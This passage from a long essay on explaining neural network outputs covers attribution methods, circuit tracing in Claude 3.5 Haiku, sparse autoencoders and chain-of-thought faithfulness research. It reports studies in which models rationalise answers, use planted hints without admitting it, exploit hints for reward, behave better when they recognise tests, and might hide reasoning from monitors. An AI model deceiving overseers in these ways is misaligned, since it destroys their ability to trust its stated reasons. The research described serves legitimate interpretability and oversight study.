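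The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with seven inputs each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants. On a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the top 11 places. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies, had a correlation of only 0.001 across single pixels.

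Krishna and colleagues suggest that as models get more complex, the methods may each go wrong in a different way. That may be part of it, but methods can also disagree when none of them is wrong, as the loan network shows. Some of the COMPAS results fit this second explanation. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures the slope at the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and both take account of how large the input is. The strong disagreements were between the slope methods and the size methods, as we should expect if they measure different things.

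More worrying is how people chose between them. In an online study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper came out, and another 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 7 had a personal rule of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them, and only 2 proposed to measure faithfulness. (The paper's claim that 86% had no principled approach rests on these 14 people.)

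Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition can easily lead to a rationalisation. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. But both explanations were of the same prediction, which the network had made in only one way, and a sensible-looking explanation is evidence of a sensible process only if it is faithful to that process.

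*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make explanations less confusing for practitioners, and it might make the networks simpler. It doesn't help anyone who has to explain a network already in use, and two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

### What an attribution leaves open

People often read an attribution as a prediction about changes. If savings has a contribution of 0, they conclude that a change in savings wouldn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry rules for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results.

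In the loan network, savings can receive an attribution of 0 even when the decision depends on them. An applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.5 scores 0.6, and so does a baseline applicant with the same income and no savings. Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore both attribute 0 to savings. But if the first applicant's savings fell to 0.4, her score would fall to 0.4 and she would lose the loan. Between 0 and 0.5, extra savings first lower the score through unit B and later raise it by the same amount through unit A. Another network, 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5), ignores savings completely and also gives her 0.6, with a contribution of 0 from savings. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two networks apart.

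Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the (average) baseline output, and linear, meaning that when a model is just a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. The theorem needs two assumptions about the setting:

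- The input in question can vary within a range around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user cares about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave as the user suspects within that range and bend freely outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition, and linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a test detects 90% of the cases where the output responds to savings, in the worst case it also gives a false positive in at least 90% of the cases where the output doesn't respond to savings.

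The theorem describes the worst case among all possible networks, and training might avoid the troublesome ones. Yampolskiy's compression proof had the same weakness, but unlike him, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether an attribution could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image test is a little artificial, since it treated each pixel as a separate input and few people want to know about a single pixel. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, because one of the datasets concerned credit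 approval.

SHAP's numbers correctly divide up the difference between the model's output and a baseline, but it is a mistake to use them to work out how small changes to the applicant's inputs would affect that output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and it recommends assigning a contribution to the group instead. For the loan network, this would mean crediting unit A's 2 points to income and savings jointly, which describes what unit A does better than any split between them.

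*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) goes further and claims that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and savings nearly always go together, two equally accurate networks may differ in which they rely on more. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must then be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs unranked. A computer has checked the proof. The result matters mainly to a lender that retrains its network and wants last year's explanations to stay true. An applicant rejected by a particular network needs only a ranking that is faithful to that network.

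Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times on altered inputs to learn how changes to the inputs affect the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials on a single input would detect this sensitivity about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a lender's short form but not for a hospital scan of a million pixels.

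## Explaining an output by the network's internal parts

Besides changing the input, an engineer with a copy of a network can read the value of every unit while the network runs, set some units to other values, and see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses this access to work out what the parts of a network do. Its researchers look for circuits, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable step of its computation. If they succeed, their causal explanation includes the steps between input and output, which a feature attribution leaves out.

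In the loan network, each unit is a circuit on its own, and a few words are enough to describe what it does. Researchers can rarely describe the units of a language model this easily.

### Why single units are hard to read

Many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

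Suppose a network has only two units but needs to represent dogs, invoices and rain. It could use these pairs of values:

- dogs: (1, 0)
- invoices: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can detect dogs by multiplying the two values by 1 and 0, adding the results and applying ReLU. For a text about dogs this gives 1. For invoices or rain it gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Detectors for invoices and rain work the same way, each with its own pair as weights. Three concepts therefore fit into two units, as long as they rarely appear in the same text. A text about both dogs and invoices gives (0.5, 0.87), and the dog and invoice detectors then each give only 0.5 instead of 1. But the first unit reacts to all three concepts, so somebody who examines it alone won't be able to give it a sensible label.

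### Separating the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the unit values x at some layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers a, known as features, and rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt copy, so the squared term measures the copying error. The sum penalises active features, which pushes most of them to 0 for any given text, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

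In the two-unit example, four features that point right, left, up and down on a graph of the two values would rebuild every pair perfectly. Invoices would need 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total activity of 1.37. Features that point along the three pairs in the list also rebuild them perfectly, but with a total activity of only 1, so their penalty is smaller. In a real network, nobody knows the right features in advance. Researchers can measure the copying error, but the four wrong features also had an error of 0, so a low error doesn't prove that the network uses those features.

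To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of copying the values at a layer, so its features can stand in for the layer's units. In their version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. Their largest transcoder was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. This transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time, and a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect match. A smaller one, for an 18-layer test model, had an error of about 11.5%. When the researchers replaced the test model's units with features, its most likely next word matched the original's on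 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text may well be better.

### Joining features into a graph

For a single prompt, the researchers rebuild the whole run of the network out of features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original values, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern it had in the original run. (Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another.) The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

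effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The effects that reach a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active is applied. There is only one way to divide up this total, unlike the loan score, where income and savings had a joint effect that no split could describe properly. However, the explanation leaves out everything the researchers have frozen.

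An attribution graph has a node for every active feature and an arrow for every effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that contribute little to the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, too many for a person to follow, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes.

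The graph describes the replacement, not the original network, so its arrows are hypotheses about the original. Researchers test them by intervening in the original network.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first find the state and then its capital. We can't tell which by changing the prompt, because replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should lead to "Sacramento" either way. The paper's graph of the model's internal steps contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin.

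The researchers left the prompt as it was, suppressed the Texas features, and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link, this swap should have made no difference. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model gave the capitals of other states, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave words that were not capitals.

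This is much better evidence than the plausibility of the diagram, but the interventions were often crude. In another experiment, the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym". The model gave a synonym in each language, but only after they raised the new features to several times their normal strength. They also usually tried the change at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Such a strong change could cause activity that never occurs in the network by itself. I therefore think the Texas swap shows that the model can get from a state to its capital in this way, but I am less sure how much of the original "Austin" came through the Texas features rather than the shortcut.

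### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots fully describe what each feature responds to on these prompts.

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path deals only with the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Near the end of the network, the results come together and the model answers 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision.)

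The pair feature works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which the model has memorised, as many people have. It may seem an unnecessary detour, but Ameisen and colleagues show that a single unit can't detect that two numbers add up to 5. A unit adds a contribution g(a) from one number to a contribution h(b) from the other and becomes active if the total is above 0. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

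g(1) + h(4) > 0 and g(2) + h(3) > 0

The sum of the four terms is then positive. The same terms make up g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of these two sums must be positive, and the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step.

The interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path shut down, the size estimate remained, and the model confidently answered 98, as we would expect if it had added 9 to itself (9 + 9 ends in 8). Likewise, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. It produced 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the pair feature, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5.

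The pair feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One of these texts cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. So the label "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" predicts the feature's effect even in contexts the researchers didn't have in mind when they chose it.

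This way of adding is rational if the estimates are reliably off by less than 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that close is always nearest to the right one. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, so it is closer to 95 than to 85. A person who added like this would have good reasons for the answer. By this standard, the model's addition has process rationality as well as outcome rationality. We know this because researchers looked at the steps.

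Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match what they found inside the model. Their new graph for the 95 in this longer conversation showed the same kinds of features as before. The graph is incomplete, so the model could have done some carrying that it misses, but the answer of 98 is good evidence that the model computed the sum mainly through the parallel paths.

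The reply still justifies the answer, since the carrying method proves that 36 + 59 is 95. But it appears to be false as a causal explanation, which makes it a rationalisation. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent separately shaped the circuits that add. They found other cases in which the model's written reasoning did not match its internal steps.

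### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this is hard to quantify, and the examples they published come from the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A researcher who wants to learn something about language models can move on to another prompt when a graph is useless, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know why a model gave one particular output.

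Some of the failures come from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered B because a feature for the letter B was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, the step that most needs explaining, because that step depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added an account of attention to the graphs.

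Error nodes also make some explanations fail. The model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, which are sometimes the ones that matter most. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for "can't answer" is active unless features for familiar names suppress it. To explain why the model made up an answer about somebody, we need to know why that feature was inactive.

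Labelling the features is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only narrower features that each covered some of the prompts, and these became narrower still as the transcoder grew. Even with addition, they thought the pair feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5 until they plotted all the sums. Most features cannot be plotted this way, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed.

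Finally, the replacement can produce the right output through different steps from the original network's. When the researchers made the same change in both networks, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but became less similar in later layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

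Other groups can check this work using tools for making the graphs, which Anthropic released in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### Poor results for sparse autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a network uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team then tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's unit values fitted to labelled examples, did better and used much less computation. The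 team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and parallel work.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a similar experience with other tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In their informal account of the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly "tricked" them, and that the autoencoders' advantage vanished once they found a strong, simple method to compare with. They do not rule out other uses.

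It is unclear how much these results tell us about explanation. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect set of features might not make a better detector. A reader there added that a probe detects harmful intent as people define it, whereas the model may use a slightly different concept. The probe is better for predicting which requests people would call harmful, but to explain why the model refused one, we need the model's concept, even if it matches ours poorly.

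I find this convincing about the detection test alone. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this test was not his only reason for changing his mind. He said that several other applications had also failed, the features had many known defects, and the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. He argued that if the method were that good, finding uses for it should not be so hard.

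Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves. In the ICML version of the paper, three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The two-unit example showed that a good copy with wrong features is possible, and this experiment suggests that it is common. Artificial data may be harder or easier to take apart than the activity of a real language model, so the percentages may not carry over. But anyone who cites a low copying error as evidence that the features are real now has to explain why it would be better evidence in a language model than it was here.

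This doesn't refute the Texas and addition results, which used transcoders and depended on interventions as well as on the copying error. If a feature had the wrong label or no real role in the network, we would have no particular reason to expect swapping it to produce "Sacramento".

### Full reverse engineering or partial understanding

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal and proposed to start from a practical problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress by whether the problem gets solved. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. Also, when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts tend to compensate,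 which makes the experiment hard to interpret.

The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for bad behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference between the network's activity on the two as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. They had no circuit diagram and only a rough idea of what was going on, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The Google DeepMind team recognises that a researcher has to make sure the change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness of being tested and not from disturbing the network in other ways.

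Supporters of partial understanding can also argue that people rarely need a complete explanation. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

Simple methods, however, need a hypothesis. To fit a probe for harmful intent, somebody must already suspect that harmful intent matters and collect examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues wanted a method with as few assumptions as possible because they expected networks to contain mechanisms that nobody would guess. They say that many of their findings did surprise them, though they acknowledge that they had not written down their expectations beforehand. Google DeepMind agrees that sparse autoencoders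 are useful for this sort of discovery. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the new approach, also objects in its opening lines that if researchers judge all work by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever won on the task, whether or not it helped anyone understand the network.

Full reverse engineering has also succeeded on a small scale. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mainly on subtraction. The larger network was accurate and reused the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. This shows that a trained network can have a complete and readable description, but a network that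 only adds is much simpler than one that can discuss any topic.

I think the choice depends on what someone wants to claim. To show that a model got to Austin partly through Texas, a researcher needs only one path and a successful swap, even if much of the network remains unexplained. But a lender's claim that its network did not use an applicant's ethnicity covers every path, including those through error nodes, so a partial graph can't support it. Lindsey and colleagues say much the same about safety checks. If their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because there would be a good chance that they had missed a problem.

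### Whether the tools would recognise a right answer

Neuroscientists have the same worry about their own methods, since nobody knows the right answer for the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on a chip that people understand completely, the one used in the Atari games console and, in nearly identical form, the Apple I. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. In place of animal behaviour, they studied the chip starting up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

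They began by removing one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but no transistor is specific to a game. The transistors form parts of simple devices, such as circuits that add two binary digits, and one game used a device that the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

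Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as some brain cells respond to light, but none of those shown had a direct role in setting the brightness. An analysis of which regions influenced which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them does not explain how it computes anything. Jonas and Kording had perfect data but did not come close to learning what an electrical engineering student learns about such a chip.

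A feature that stops a behaviour when researchers suppress it could be another Donkey Kong transistor, and I would be very worried about attribution graphs if suppression were the only test. But swapping Texas for California also tests what the feature represents, because the swap should produce one particular wrong answer out of many. The *Polymer* citation is reassuring for a different reason. The mistake Jonas and Kording warned about is naming a part after the task in which it happened to turn up, and the researchers checked the pair feature in tasks that have little in common except addition. Jonas and Kording also thought that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is roughly what 10,000 addition prompts do. The case is weaker for features with labels like "harmful request", because nobody can list all the inputs.

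Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks, but doubts that a system with a known answer is the best place to do it. People who know the answer may unknowingly steer the analysis towards it, and may design methods that find only the sort of mechanism they expect. She would rather use trained networks that nobody understands and grade each method by its results. Meaningless results rank lowest, followed by results that offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, then results that suggest an experiment, and finally results that the experiment confirms. For example, if an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits identifies some activity as noise, removing that activity should make the network more accurate.

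The Texas swap and most of the addition experiments would get Lindsay's top grade. But she also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and to report every result, so that they don't leave out the failures. The nearest thing Lindsey and colleagues offer to such a record is their figure of about a quarter, which is the share of prompts on which they found the graph satisfying, not the share on which an experiment confirmed it.

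## Explaining an output by the model's own stated reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Lee expects legal demands for explanations to lead to machines that can justify any decision, and doubts that their justifications will help anyone understand the output.

### A machine that can justify any decision

Lee also sketches how to build such a machine. One network receives the facts of a case and a decision, and writes an explanation. A second receives a decision and an explanation, and guesses whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. As they train against each other, the second gets better at spotting machine-written explanations and the first gets better at writing explanations that pass as human. Lee suggests fine-tuning a language model to serve as the first network. In his example, that network receives the same criminal case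 twice, once with the verdict "convict" and once with "acquit", and writes an explanation for each. Someone then has to choose between the explanations, and Lee asks whether that choice would score the machines or decide the case.

This design doesn't take into account how the decision was made. For example, the loan network refused one applicant because her modest savings lowered her score. Human loan officers don't write such things, so the judge would classify this faithful explanation as machine-made. Training would then push the generator towards a more usual explanation, such as doubts about whether her income is steady, even though the network has no input for that. In cases like hers, a judge that is better at recognizing human writing pushes the generator further from the truth.

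Language models have partly proved Lee right, though no law brought this about. After learning from a large body of text, a model is usually trained in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning it imitates example answers, and in preference training it then learns to favour answers that a person or another model preferred over ones they rejected. Preference training works a little like Lee's judge, because it rewards an explanation for how it reads.

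In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) followed this process in OLMo-3, whose developers published a copy of the model from each stage of training. They planted a wrong answer in each of 100 questions and sampled 20 replies to each. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one, and wrote that it was giving in. After preference training, it followed the planted answer less often. When it did, it tended to rework its argument until it reached that answer, which it presented as its own insight. A final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not undo this. This description comes from reading transcripts from one family of models, and Dhoot and colleagues do not claim that it holds for others. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a rationalisation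 when it used the schoolbook method to explain how it had added 36 and 59, and nobody had set out to train it to do so.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. The model computes the answer partly from this text, so different reasoning can lead to a different answer. An explanation that the user asks for afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. It could still be faithful, but only if the model can recover how it computed the answer.

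A chain of thought can be unfaithful too. The network may have settled on an answer before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning may then only be a justification for it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues argued that this is possible only for fairly easy tasks. A model passes numbers through its layers once to produce each word, and the fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

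Suppose a prompt contains a tag with the supposed answer, "D". A model can copy this without comment. Now suppose the hint is instead that the answer is the remainder when 37 × 14 + 9 is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A and 3 for D. To use this hint, most models would probably have to write out 518, then 527, then 3. Anyone who read the reasoning could then see that they had used it, unless they had learned to write their steps in a hidden code.

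### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Nobody knows the full set of causes behind a model's answer, so researchers add a cause of their own and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert or by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but the cause of the shift did not appear in their chains of thought.

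Those models had not been specially trained to reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested two that had. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and there were six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that failed to acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

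Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a hint led the model to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

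The rate depends heavily on the definition. Young also scored the same texts with a program that looked for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by a Claude Sonnet 4 judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
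| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword program counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B on other grounds passes the keyword test but may well fail the judge's. Neither method is obviously wrong, but a single percentage for "faithfulness" doesn't show which one was used. The experiment also ran each question only once without a hint. A model that wavers between two options could have switched to the hinted one by chance, in which case it would have been right not to mention the hint.

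Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning. In Young's keyword counts, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases from 12 models. The hint was acknowledged only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A loan applicant who gets the answer without the reasoning would usually not learn which factor changed the result.

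### Hints that take work to use

Emmons and colleagues tested their argument about difficult tasks only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so that it had less need of a hint. They measured how often each model followed a hint to a wrong option without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose the same option without a hint.

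With simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With difficult hints that required a calculation, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still often followed the difficult hints, but it almost always stated that it had. The largest remaining difference was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different kind of difficult hint.

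These numbers are encouraging for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, but slightly less so than they appear, because most models stopped following the hint when it became difficult to decode. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether those models were unable to decode it or were less likely to act on it once they had to reason in writing. A model more strongly disposed to give the hinted answer might behave differently.

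Which tasks are difficult also varies by model. The researchers tried five kinds of hint at three levels and compared each model's success at decoding them with and without a chain of thought. Most of the models needed the written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did, losing at most 12 percentage points without them. So one model may need to write out its reasoning for a task that another can do without writing any.

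The models mostly wrote down their steps even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and kind of hint, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it was 30% or lower. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. If so, other training could remove it, particularly if developers penalise models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

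### Does silence about a hint prove unfaithfulness?

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments don't distinguish between the two. A network computes along many paths at once, and any readable text has to leave most of them out.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these supposedly unfaithful texts with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the model had been using the text. They also swapped reasoning between prompts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, "old" the reasoning a model writes without the hint,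 and "new" the reasoning it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. Averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(hint, old) − p(no hint, old)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new) − p(no hint, old)

The indirect effect measures how far the new text moves the model towards the hinted answer when the hint is removed. With the professor hint, it was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The written argument therefore partly caused the models' answers and was not a mere rationalisation.

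This is a sound correction to the claim that such reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, but it is less help to the reader. Someone who sees a tidy argument for B has no reason to discount it unless told that a professor's opinion influenced it. An incomplete explanation misleads when it omits something that would have changed the reader's mind, as the explanations in these experiments usually do.

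Zaman and Srivastava's other main result is weaker. They sampled many replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the short text had merely left the hint out. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its replies would also reach that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and a user normally receives only one reply. With the data tag as the hint, extra samples hardly raised the chance for the small models.

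According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), metrics for detecting unfaithful reasoning fail on the questions that models answer wrongly, where a warning would be most useful. The paper also cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who looked for hint-driven reasoning in the network's activity instead of its text. Probes applied to the activity after the reasoning did better than a monitor that read the text, and probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor. In those experiments, at least, much of what the text could reveal about the hint was already present in the network's activity before the model started writing.

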